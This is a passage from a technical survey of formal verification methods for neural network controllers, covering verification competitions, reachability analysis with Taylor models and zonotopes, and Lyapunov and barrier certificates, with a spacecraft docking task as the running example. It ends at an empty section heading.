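Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

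The competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the correct answer is known in advance. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of an image-recognition benchmark, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, so wrong proofs could easily go unnoticed. ACT also had ten answers counted as wrong on other benchmarks. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

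SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, so the estimated range may leave out some outputs the network can produce. Its developer describes its "verified" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

Rounding is another source of error. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, which is true of the algorithm in exact arithmetic. However, the program used floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. The network on board a spacecraft also rounds its results, possibly in a different way from the verifier. Engineers can reduce the risk by adding a safety margin larger than these errors. If the thrust limit is 0.1 newtons, for example, they can use the verifier to prove that thrust never exceeds 0.099 newtons.

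### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A counterexample shows one failure, but engineers repairing a controller also need to know how far the failure extends. Some methods therefore compute the whole set of inputs that lead to forbidden outputs. In the small example with the requirement $y\le 0.8$, this set consists of all $x$ below −0.8 or above 0.8, which is 20 percent of the input range. Engineers can use this set to decide where to collect more training data or which states a run-time safeguard should avoid.

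Computing the unsafe set exactly is harder than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues classify it as #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic problem. They report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a network for vertical collision avoidance. PREMAP, an approximate method, found 90.8 percent of the unsafe set in 12.8 seconds. ε-ProVe, which relies on sampling, found 90.5 percent in 0.65 seconds with an error of 0.02 percent. On a harder task, in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79 percent.

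The unsafe share of the input range equals the probability of a forbidden action only if all inputs are equally likely. In the example, violations would be much rarer than 20 percent if sensor noise kept $x$ close to zero.

Probabilistic verifiers estimate or bound this probability instead of requiring every input to be safe, so they can handle larger networks. Marzari and colleagues note that early methods needed restrictive assumptions about the noise, while the newer PT-LiRPA combines linear relaxation with sampling and assumes no specific noise model. The result is weaker than a proof for all inputs because it allows a small chance that the bound is wrong or that a forbidden action occurs.

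### Safe decisions can add up to an unsafe run

Even a proof that covers every input applies to one decision at a time. Suppose a verifier proves that the docking controller never commands more than 0.1 newtons along either axis within 10 m of the chief. A controller that always pushes towards the chief with 0.1 newtons satisfies this property in every state. Each second of thrust adds about 0.008 m/s to the speed of the 12 kg deputy, so a deputy that starts at rest 5 m away breaks the speed limit after about 25 seconds, when it is still about 2.5 m from the chief. To find this failure, a verifier must also carry the bounds on each action through the equations of motion and check which states the deputy can reach after many steps.

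## Checking the closed loop over a fixed time

Reachability analysis covers the plant as well as the network. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from the starting set up to a chosen time. If no state in this set is unsafe, no run from the starting set can break the safety requirement within that time.

### One control period at a time

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2023) describes the procedure that most tools follow. For each control period, the tool first bounds the actions that the network can choose from the current set of states. It then propagates that set through the plant's equations of motion, holding the action constant. The result covers the whole period, so the tool also detects violations between readings. The states at the end of the period form the starting set for the next one. The tool checks whether any set overlaps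 the unsafe region. If the controller must reach a goal by a deadline, the tool also checks that the whole set lies inside the goal region at that time.

The docking controller that always pushes towards the chief with 0.1 newtons adds 0.0083 m/s to the deputy's speed towards the chief each second. Suppose the deputy starts between 4.9 and 5.1 m away, drifting towards or away from the chief at up to 0.01 m/s. After one second, its speed towards the chief is between −0.002 and 0.018 m/s, and after 24 seconds it is between 0.19 and 0.21 m/s. The speed limit is then about 0.205 m/s, so the set of possible states overlaps the unsafe region. After 26 seconds, even the lowest possible speed is 0.207 m/s, so every run has broken the limit.

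This controller always takes the same action, so its bounds are exact. With a real network, the bounds are looser and an overlap is inconclusive, so tools search for counterexamples separately. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats it with set computations, because an ordinary simulation is only approximate.

For nonlinear plants, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the closed loop reaches a given state. Reachability tools therefore over-approximate the set of reachable states, and their usefulness depends on how quickly the approximation errors grow.

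### How errors grow

A system with one state variable is enough to show the problem:

$$x' = x + u,\qquad u=-0.5x$$

Here $x$ is the state at one reading, $u$ the controller's action and $x'$ the state at the next reading. Each step halves the state, so if $x$ starts between −1 and 1, its true range is ±0.5 after one step and about ±0.03 after five.

A simple tool might bound the action first and then add that range to the state's. The action lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool computes a range of ±1.5 for $x'$. This range includes the case where $x=1$ and $u=0.5$, but the controller outputs $u=0.5$ only when $x=-1$. Repeating this mistake multiplies the range by 1.5 at every step, which gives about ±7.6 after five steps, 243 times the true range. After 40 steps, the number in the docking benchmark, the computed range would be about ±11 million, although the true values would all be within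 a trillionth of zero.

The bounds on the network's output were exact at every step, so all of the error came from treating $x$ and $u$ as independent. A better verifier for single decisions would not have helped. The tool has to track how the action depends on the state.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation already provides a record of this dependence, because it encloses the network between two linear functions of its input. Suppose a network is only roughly linear, and its action always lies within 0.05 of $-0.5x$. Adding $x$ to both bounds gives

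$$0.5x-0.05\;\le\;x'\;\le\;0.5x+0.05$$

The range is ±0.55 after one step and about ±0.13 after five. Each step halves the earlier errors and adds a new one of 0.05. If the tool treated $x$ and $u$ as independent, the range after five steps would be about ±8.3.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) both build on such bounds. The second treats the network and the plant's equations as a single function and bounds the complete step from $x$ to $x'$. Larger networks take more computation to bound. According to *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), the computation for $k$ layers of $M$ neurons grows in proportion to $k^2M^3$. By this formula, widening each layer from 20 neurons, as in the redesigned docking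 network, to 256, as in the original, increases the computation about 2,000 times.

A tool can lose information between steps even when its bounds for each step are good. If it stores each new set of states as a box, with one interval per variable, it loses any relationship between the variables. Suppose the plant rotates a square of states by 45° at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is about 1.41 times as wide as the original square. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. The tool can avoid this growth, called the wrapping effect, by combining the eight rotations and computing a box only at the end.

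### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the activation function tanh satisfies

$$\tanh(x)\in x-\frac{x^3}{3}+[-0.004,\;0.004]$$

The polynomial can approximate each later state as a function of the starting state and the time, which preserves the dependence on the starting state from step to step. Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that do this from those that store only the range of possible states. Their tool, POLAR-Express, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer and then through the plant's equations.

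A standard Taylor expansion cannot describe the kink in a ReLU, so POLAR-Express uses a different polynomial there. For inputs between −1 and 1, a quadratic version is

$$\text{ReLU}(x)\in\left(\frac{x+1}{2}\right)^2-0.125+[-0.125,\;0.125]$$

The error interval is 0.25 wide, half the width that a straight line through the same end points would need.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability* carries the polynomials through a control period by adding the action to the state as an extra variable. The same equations then cover both state and action, and the extra variable's rate of change is set to zero so that the action stays constant until the next decision.

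The amount of computation depends on the degree of the polynomial and the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 35 coefficients with four variables and 455 with twelve. At degree 5, it has up to 126 and 6,188. Tools therefore use low degrees and put the higher-degree terms into the error interval. That interval is also subject to the wrapping effect, so POLAR-Express delays converting it into a box as it passes through the network.

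### Zonotopes

Zonotopes, the sets of the form $c+G\beta$ used in set-based training, preserve the action's dependence on the state through shared factors. In the one-variable example, let the state be $x=\beta$, with $\beta$ between −1 and 1. The roughly linear network's action is then $-0.5\beta+0.05\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a new factor, also between −1 and 1, that represents the approximation error. Because the state and action share the same $\beta$, their sum is $0.5\beta+0.05\gamma$, which again has a range of ±0.55.

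This works only if the tool keeps track of which factor is which when it passes a set from the network analysis to the plant analysis. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) labels the factors and keeps the labels throughout the loop. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of factors, so they can describe curved sets.

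For a linear plant such as the docking equations, a tool can represent the effect of a ReLU network exactly. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) does this by adding a factor with only two possible values for each neuron at each step. A network with 40 ReLU neurons therefore adds 1,600 of these factors over 40 steps and 18,000 over a 450-step approach. Checking whether the set of reachable states contains an unsafe one then requires a search over the factors, which in the worst case takes exponential time.

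*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a similar choice for tools that use mixed-integer solvers. In concrete reachability, the tool solves one step at a time and starts each step from the set computed for the previous one. In symbolic reachability, it solves several steps as a single problem, which preserves the dependence between the steps but makes the problem much larger.

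Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much the loss of dependence matters. They ran several tools on 24 small cases with two to four state variables. One combination used α,β-CROWN to bound the network and Flow* for the plant, and passed only ranges between them. It decided two cases, while POLAR-Express decided all 24. CORA decided 22, so sets other than Taylor models can also work well. Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express and chose the settings for the other tools.

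More seriously, they also found that on a quadrotor task with 12 state variables, some simulated runs left the set that CORA had computed, so the set was not an over-approximation. Plotting simulations over the computed sets is a quick way to look for such errors, but runs that stay inside the sets do not prove that the result is sound.

### The cost of splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of steps and variables. In the one-variable example, suppose $x$ must lie within ±0.5 after five steps. The simple tool computed a range of ±7.6, but it can prove the requirement if it cuts the starting interval into 17 equal pieces. For ten steps, it needs 116 pieces. With four such variables, the five-step proof would take $17^4$, or about 84,000, boxes.

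Tools can reduce the number of pieces by using better bounds and by choosing which variables to split. In the 2026 ARCH competition, CROWN-Reach divided a quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. It split each of the three position variables into eight and one velocity variable into two, and left the other two velocity variables whole. Dividing all six variables into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces. The proof took 3,466 seconds, so at the same rate the finer division would have taken about ten days.

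Splitting makes it easy to check the pieces in parallel because they don't depend on each other. Partial results are also useful because they show engineers which pieces a tool has proved safe and which remain undecided.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The ARCH competition ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax on the same server. The times for immrax are not directly comparable with the others because it assumes continuous feedback, while the other three tools analyse controllers that hold each action constant between readings. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models.

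The networks in the 12 benchmarks are small by the standards of network verification. Sasaki and colleagues report that none has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. They describe only the docking and navigation controllers as trained by reinforcement learning, and several of the others learned to imitate an existing controller. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how hard it is to verify controllers trained by reinforcement learning, although the verification method is the same either way.

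The following table shows five of the harder cases for the three sample-and-hold tools.

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching a small goal region | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9 s | 3 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
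| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Docking, full starting set | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result listed | undecided |

No tool was best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach but could not decide the double pendulum, which the other two tools verified. It is therefore worth trying several tools before concluding that a controller is too hard to verify. Repeating a proof with a different tool also guards against software errors, such as the earlier one in CORA.

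The number of state variables does not explain the results. Two tools verified the quadrotor, which has 12, but docking has only four and remains unsolved. Only six of the quadrotor's variables vary at the start, each between −0.4 and 0.4, and its controller has to bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m. JuliaReach could prove this only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004. Shrinking all six ranges a hundredfold leaves a trillionth of the original volume, so a verification result means little without the starting set.

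The cart-pole result has the same limitation. CORA's proof took 227 seconds and covered less than 3 percent of the starting volume. The pole must be almost still and upright, with the cart within 0.001 m of the centre, from the eighth second to the tenth. The tool has to carry its bounds through 400 decisions before that requirement applies.

The tools improved mostly in speed between 2025 and 2026. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, tested five tools, including the four from 2026, on the same 12 benchmarks. Those four tools' verdicts hardly changed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software.

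Changing the controller can help more than changing the verification tool. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) train controllers that divide the state space into regions and use one linear formula in each. The verifier can therefore represent the controller exactly within each region. On their own cart-pole task, two tools for ordinary networks, Verisig 2.0 and an earlier version of POLAR-Express, stopped after 20 steps because the errors had become too large. Tian and colleagues verified their piecewise-linear controller in 151 seconds.

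On a quadrotor, the same two tools reached their two-hour limit after two steps, while verifying the piecewise-linear controller took 1,054 seconds for 15 steps. That controller had only one region, which makes it a single linear formula, so the result is better evidence about the advantage of a simple controller than about the verification of complex ones. Wang and colleagues verified a quadrotor with an ordinary network in about nine minutes. Their network was the same size as the one on which the tools timed out in Tian and colleagues' test, so size alone does not determine whether a proof succeeds.

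### Why docking remains unsolved

The docking benchmark leaves almost no room for error at the start. At the nearest corner of the starting set, 70 m from the chief along each axis, the fastest deputy moves at 0.28 m/s along each axis. Its total speed is 0.396 m/s, which is 0.007 m/s below the limit of 0.403 m/s. If it flies straight towards the chief with its thrusters off, it breaks the limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls as it comes closer. The verifier must therefore prove that the controller brakes before then.

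If a tool represents the possible velocities as a box, each side can move outward by only 0.005 m/s before the fastest corner crosses the limit. A thrust of about 0.06 newtons along both axes, 6 percent of the maximum, adds that much in one second. A tool that treated velocity and thrust as independent would combine the fastest velocity with the strongest thrust the network commands anywhere in the starting set, so the proof can fail within the first second if the network ever accelerates a slow deputy with more than 0.06 newtons along both axes.

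CORA stopped without a verdict after 95 seconds and JuliaReach after 7 seconds, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. JuliaReach's developers then halved the range of starting velocities to ±0.14 m/s, keeping the starting positions, network and speed limit the same, and the tool verified the controller in about 7 seconds. The change lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s and increased the margin below the speed limit from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s.

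Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit for the lack of a full proof. JuliaReach's partial success suggests that the small margin matters at least as much, since the limit was just as nonlinear in the smaller problem. Results on an earlier version of the docking task also suggest this. Wang and colleagues included the speed limit as a fifth state variable and started the deputy in a square 2 m wide, at a single velocity of about 0.195 m/s. The lowest limit there was 0.270 m/s. POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach each proved in at most 46 seconds that the deputy obeys the limit for 120 control steps, three times as many as in the competition. That task also had a smaller network, with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256, so the margin was not the only difference.

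A full proof for docking is possible with other controllers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* repaired table-based controllers and then certified them from a larger starting region.

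## Proving safety and arrival without a time limit

Reachability tools compute the sets of states a system can reach up to a fixed time, but a docking run can take 450 steps, and a cruise controller has no last step. Proofs without a time limit use induction. They establish a fact about one step from every relevant state, and the fact then applies to all later steps. For controllers, the fact usually concerns a certificate, a function $V$ that assigns a number to each state.

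### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The oldest certificates are Lyapunov functions, which the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. They generalise the idea of energy. A pendulum with friction keeps losing energy until it hangs still, and we can conclude that it will stop without calculating its path. In the same way, a Lyapunov function is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. For controllers that act in steps, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ per step:

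$$V(x_{t+1})\;\le\;(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

With $\kappa=0.1$, less than 0.003 percent of the initial value of $V$ remains after 100 steps. The state therefore approaches the target, though it may never reach it exactly. A $V$ that only had to fall at every step would not guarantee this, because it could level off above zero, as the sequence 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on does by never dropping below 1.

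The region of attraction is the set of states from which the closed loop converges to the target. A Lyapunov function $V$ usually proves convergence for part of this region, the states where $V$ is below some level $\rho$. Because $V$ decreases along a run, a run that starts with $V$ below $\rho$ stays in this part of the region.

A barrier function proves safety. Its value is above a threshold in every unsafe state and below it in every starting state, and no step takes it from below the threshold to above. The value does not have to fall, so a controller that held the deputy 99 m from the chief forever could have a barrier function, but not a Lyapunov function with docking as its target. Engineers also use barrier functions at run time to filter out unsafe actions.

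### One certificate for safety and arrival

A reach-while-avoid task needs both properties. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine them in a single function. For two thresholds $\alpha>\beta$ and a minimum fall $\epsilon>0$, it must satisfy three conditions:

1. $V(x)\le\beta$ in every starting state.
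2. $V(x)-V(x')\ge\epsilon$ in every state $x$ outside the goal with $V(x)\le\beta$, where $x'$ is the next state.
3. $V(x)\ge\alpha$ in every unsafe state.

A run starts with $V$ at or below $\beta$, and each step lowers $V$ until the run reaches the goal. Unsafe states have values of at least $\alpha$, so the run cannot enter one. The run must also reach the goal, because $V$ cannot keep falling by $\epsilon$ forever. If $\psi$ is the lowest value of $V$, the run arrives within $(\beta-\psi)/\epsilon$ steps. The conditions do not restrict what happens after arrival or between readings.

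For example, the one-variable closed loop $x'=0.5x$ starts within 1 of zero, and its goal is to come within 0.1 of zero. States at a distance of 2 or more are unsafe. With $V(x)=|x|$, the first condition holds for $\beta=1$ and the third for $\alpha=2$. Outside the goal, each step lowers $V$ by $0.5|x|$, which is more than 0.05, so the second condition holds for $\epsilon=0.05$.

In 18 steps, $V$ would fall by at least 0.9, from at most 1 to at most 0.1, so every run arrives within 18 steps. The true worst case is four steps, with $V$ going from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625. The bound is loose because it assumes that every step lowers $V$ by only the smallest amount, which happens just outside the goal. But the proof needs no simulation, and its length doesn't depend on how many steps it takes to reach the goal.

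### Training and checking a neural certificate

Nobody can guess a formula like $|x|$ for a neural controller and a spacecraft, so researchers train a second network to serve as $V$. A training program samples states and adds up penalties for violations of the conditions. For the second condition, the penalty at a state $x$ is

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(V(x')-V(x)+\epsilon+\delta\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. In the docking study, $\epsilon+\delta$ is 0.0001. If $V$ falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in one step, the penalty is zero. If it rises to 0.65, the penalty is 0.0501, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

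The program adjusts the controller as well as the certificate, so the controller that passes verification is not the one that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. The method does not establish whether the original controller was safe. In *Safe and Reliable Training*, Mandal and colleagues first train the certificate alone for a few rounds, because a certificate with random weights would push the controller in arbitrary directions.

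Once the penalties on the samples reach zero, a network verifier searches all states in the set for a violation. It only has to check one step of the closed loop, which takes one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, for $V(x)$ and $V(x')$. In the docking study, these three networks have 160 hidden neurons in total. Checking a typical 50-step run of the same controller would take 50 copies of it, with 2,000 hidden neurons in total.

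The program then retrains the networks on any counterexamples and several states near each one, so that they learn to correct the whole neighbourhood. Computer scientists call this loop of checking and retraining counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The proof does not rely on the training being correct, because the check rejects any invalid certificate.

The proof of arrival also requires $V$ to have a lowest value. Mandal and colleagues argue that it must, because a network in floating-point arithmetic has only finitely many possible outputs. To find this value, they use the verifier Marabou to check whether $V$ can be lower than the lowest value found so far, and repeat the check until it cannot.

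### The docking proofs

Before training certificates, Mandal and colleagues trained docking controllers of seven sizes with ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each 4,000 times. The deputy started at rest, at most 10 m from the chief along each axis. All but the smallest network docked in at least 99 percent of runs. Safety showed no clear pattern across sizes. The speed limit was obeyed in 30 percent of runs with 16 neurons per layer, 5 percent with 32, 100 percent with 64 and 92 percent with 200. For the proofs, they chose two layers of 20 neurons for the controller and two of 30 for the certificate, the smallest sizes for which the training loop finished in a reasonable time.

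The unsafe set contained all states above the speed limit and all positions more than 1 m outside the starting square. The group made five attempts per starting square and allowed 12 hours for each attempt.

Plain certificates almost always failed, so the group introduced filtered certificates. A few lines of code around the network return −10 if the state is in the goal and 1.2 if it is unsafe. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=1.00001$, the third condition holds automatically. The second condition also becomes easier to learn, because a step into the goal always lowers the value.

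Filtering was not enough for starts more than 3 m away, so the researchers also chained certificates. The first controller brings the deputy from within 3 m to the docking square. The second starts from within 5 m, and its goal is any state where the first certificate is at most $\beta$. The first proof covers all such states, so a simple program can switch to the first controller there. Further stages extend the starting region in the same way.

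| Starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Chain of filtered certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 m along each axis | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours | not needed |
| up to 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours | not needed |
| up to 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| up to 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| up to 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| up to 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5 |

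The times are averages over the successful attempts, and the last column counts attempts at the final stage of a chain. The largest square needed five stages. Mandal and colleagues put the total at a little over nine hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage. But each stage's listed time is longer than the total for the stages before it, so the times may already include the earlier stages, in which case the total was 5.7 hours.

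These are full proofs that the deputy docks and never breaks the speed limit on the way, which neither the competition tools nor the earlier work on this controller had achieved. However, the region is small, since a square reaching 11 m along each axis has only 0.7 percent of the area of the original circle of 150 m radius. The deputy must also start at rest. The table-based controllers of *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair* obey the speed limit from much farther away.

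The proof of arrival also doesn't give a useful deadline. With a minimum fall of $\epsilon=10^{-7}$ per step and a goal value of −10, the formula $(\beta-\psi)/\epsilon$ gives a limit of at least 110 million steps, or three and a half years at one decision per second. In simulation, controllers of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps.

### k-induction

We can also use induction without a certificate. To prove that the deputy always obeys the speed limit, we could try to show that if it obeys the limit now, it will obey it one second later. Suppose it is 50 m away along the $y$ axis and flying straight at the chief at the limit, 0.303 m/s. If it coasts for a second, the limit falls by 0.0006 m/s and the deputy is too fast. The proof therefore fails unless the controller brakes with at least 0.0075 newtons in this state, even if no real run ever reaches it.

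k-induction makes the proof easier by looking at $k$ steps at once. For a safety property, it assumes that the property has held for $k$ steps in a row and shows that it holds at the next, which excludes many unreachable states. For arrival, engineers look for a quantity that always falls within $k$ steps. The obvious choice for docking is the distance to the chief, but the deputy sometimes moves away first. Mandal and colleagues therefore proved that either the Manhattan distance or the sum of the two velocity components' absolute values is lower after $k$ steps. If the distance never fell, the velocity sum would have to fall again and again until it was negative, which is impossible.

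Along each axis, the proof covers positions up to 25 m from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. The group began with 25 regions and split those that took too long, ending with 71. For each region, a program raised $k$ until Marabou found no counterexample. Half the regions needed at most three steps and 1.8 seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the chief were the most difficult.

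This region is larger than the one covered by the certificates and includes starts where the deputy is already moving, but the proof shows only that the deputy eventually moves towards the chief. To prove arrival, the group would also have to show that a deputy moving towards the chief always gets closer by a minimum amount within some number of steps. The proof also assumes that the deputy stays in the checked region, although the speed limit allows velocities above 0.2 m/s.

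### Reachability methods that failed on docking

Mandal and colleagues tried three other methods on the docking task. In one, they started from a set of states and repeatedly computed a new set containing every state the deputy could reach in $k$ steps, but they never found a sequence in which one of these sets lay entirely inside the goal. In another, they worked backwards from the goal, looking for sets from which every run enters the previous set, but they had difficulty making those sets large enough.

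The third method divided positions up to 10 m along each axis and velocities up to 1.6 m/s into cells. Marabou determined which cells the deputy could reach from each cell in one step, and the program drew an arrow for each possibility. If the arrows formed no cycles and none led out of the region, every run would reach the goal. In practice, the arrows formed many cycles, even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path out of the region.

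Many of these paths do not correspond to any real run. An arrow from cell A to cell B means that some state in A leads to B, but the next arrow may start from a different state in B. One path in the results comes within about 2 m of the chief along each axis, then reverses and drifts out past 8 m, though a single run may not be able to take all of these steps. Cells with velocities near zero caused the most trouble, because the deputy can leave them in either direction.

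### Larger regions of attraction

Certificates for stability have developed separately from the docking work, mostly on standard control problems. Before 2024, researchers typically drew a box around the target, proved that $V$ decreases everywhere in it, and then took the largest region $V<\rho$ that fits inside. Yang and colleagues show that this method can leave out starting points that converge. In their two-dimensional example, each step shrinks both coordinates by 10 percent, so every run that starts in the square between −1 and 1 converges without leaving it. With $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$, the older method certifies only the circle inside the square, which covers 3.14 of the square's area of 4.

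Their own condition requires that, for each state in the box, either $V(x)\ge\rho$, which puts the state outside the certified region, or $V$ falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. In the example, this certifies the whole square. They also find counterexamples during training with a fast gradient-based search and use the verifier α,β-CROWN only for the final proof.

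This let Yang and colleagues address a harder problem, controllers that cannot measure the full state. One of their controllers receives the angle of a pendulum but not its speed, so a second network estimates the missing values, and the certificate must cover both the true state and the estimation error. They report the first formal proofs for neural controllers of this kind, on the pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

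*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* followed later in 2024. Li, Zhong and colleagues compared both methods with their own in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025). The table gives the average volume of the region found in each case. Volumes are comparable only within a row, because the variables have different units.

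| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | *Certified Training* | Li and colleagues | Support for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | proof |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 24 | 15 | 122 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not tested | 0.93 | 306 | proof |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | search for counterexamples |
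| Quadrotor in space | 12 | not tested | not tested | 1.2 billion | simulated runs |

The planar quadrotor's region is about 150,000 times larger than the previous best, but in six dimensions that is a factor of only about seven per variable. Li and colleagues also did not fully prove the result. They proved that runs cannot leave a certain region around the target, but not that they converge, and this partial proof took 58 hours. For the 12-variable quadrotor, longer searches still found states that violate the conditions, although a million simulated runs all converged.

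Proofs for the two-variable systems took at most four seconds. For one of these systems, dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear arithmetic used in earlier studies, took almost 11 hours. The cart-pole proof took 21 hours. It shows only that every run enters a small zone around the target and stays there, because the trained $V$ is not exactly zero at the target and small violations nearby are unavoidable. Li and colleagues assume that the controller reacts continuously, so their proofs do not directly cover a sample-and-hold controller.

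The training has two stages. The first pushes $V$ towards a function that is below 1 exactly where runs converge, using sample states from both sides of the estimated boundary and enlarging the training box as runs reach farther. The second retrains on counterexamples. On the cart-pole, the second stage alone never produced a working controller. The first stage alone produced controllers that passed every simulation but failed verification, and only the two together led to proofs. Apparently, retraining on counterexamples can remove the last violations only if the certificate is already nearly correct.

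Other recent studies reduce what the network has to learn or what engineers have to know about the plant. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a quadratic formula to the network to give the certificate some structure. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to verify the conditions for a controller that was learned from data and levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables. Numerical results suggest that the ball's true region of attraction is larger than the proved one.

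### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that combine computer commands with differential equations. A typical safety statement in it has the form

$$\text{pre}\;\rightarrow\;[(\text{ctl};\,\text{env})^*]\;\text{post}$$

The statement means that if a run starts in a state that satisfies "pre", then "post" holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the plant responds. Engineers prove such statements with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

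The term "ctl" usually stands for a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including the network typically makes a proof without a time limit infeasible. With an envelope, the theorem prover shows that every allowed action keeps the plant safe. To prove safety for all time, a separate network verifier then only has to show that each single decision the network can make is an allowed action.

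*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) illustrates this with a robot at distance $p$ from a wall. Every $T$ seconds the robot chooses a speed $v$ towards the wall, and the envelope allows any $v\ge 0$ with $Tv\le p$. After one period the distance is $p-Tv$, which cannot be negative. The same argument applies to every later period, so the robot never hits the wall.

### Rounding errors over unlimited time

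The robot's proof assumes exact arithmetic. When the robot touches the wall, its only allowed speed is zero, so any positive rounding error drives it into the wall and breaks the proof. Stopping earlier only delays the collision. If the robot is meant to stop 1 m away but rounding leaves it with a speed of one millionth of a metre per second, it reaches the wall after about 12 days. A proof for unlimited time must account for this error, even though a proof that covers only an hour would not reveal it.

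Teuber and colleagues therefore treat control as a game. The controller picks an action, and an opponent then changes it by up to a fixed amount $\delta$. An envelope is robust if in every state it contains at least one action that remains safe whatever the opponent does. The robot's envelope is not robust for any $\delta$ above zero. Letting the robot reverse makes the envelope robust, because the robot can back away to compensate for the opponent's change. Engineers then have to prove that the network always picks an action that remains safe under such changes.

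This check exposed a flaw in an envelope for adaptive cruise control that earlier work had proved safe. The envelope allowed the car to come so close to the car ahead that it could avoid a crash only by braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved that a network with 256 ReLU neurons stays within it even if its acceleration command is off by up to 1.0. The verifier took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes for exact arithmetic.

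They also verified two of the networks in the vertical collision-avoidance system, the ones used when the current advisory is "do not climb" or "do not descend". The full set of networks is unsafe. These networks choose from a list of advisories, so any error changes the choice somewhere along the boundary between two advisories, and the proof must show that both are safe there. Another program, Daisy, then generated code for each network with rounding errors that provably stay within the allowed amount.

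The docking certificates have much less room for error. Their proofs guarantee only that the certificate's value falls by at least $10^{-7}$ per step, which is about the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1. Rounding in the on-board controller or in the verifier could cancel a fall that small. The training target was a fall of $10^{-4}$, so the actual fall is probably larger in most states, but the proofs do not establish that.

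### Whether certificates only move the difficulty

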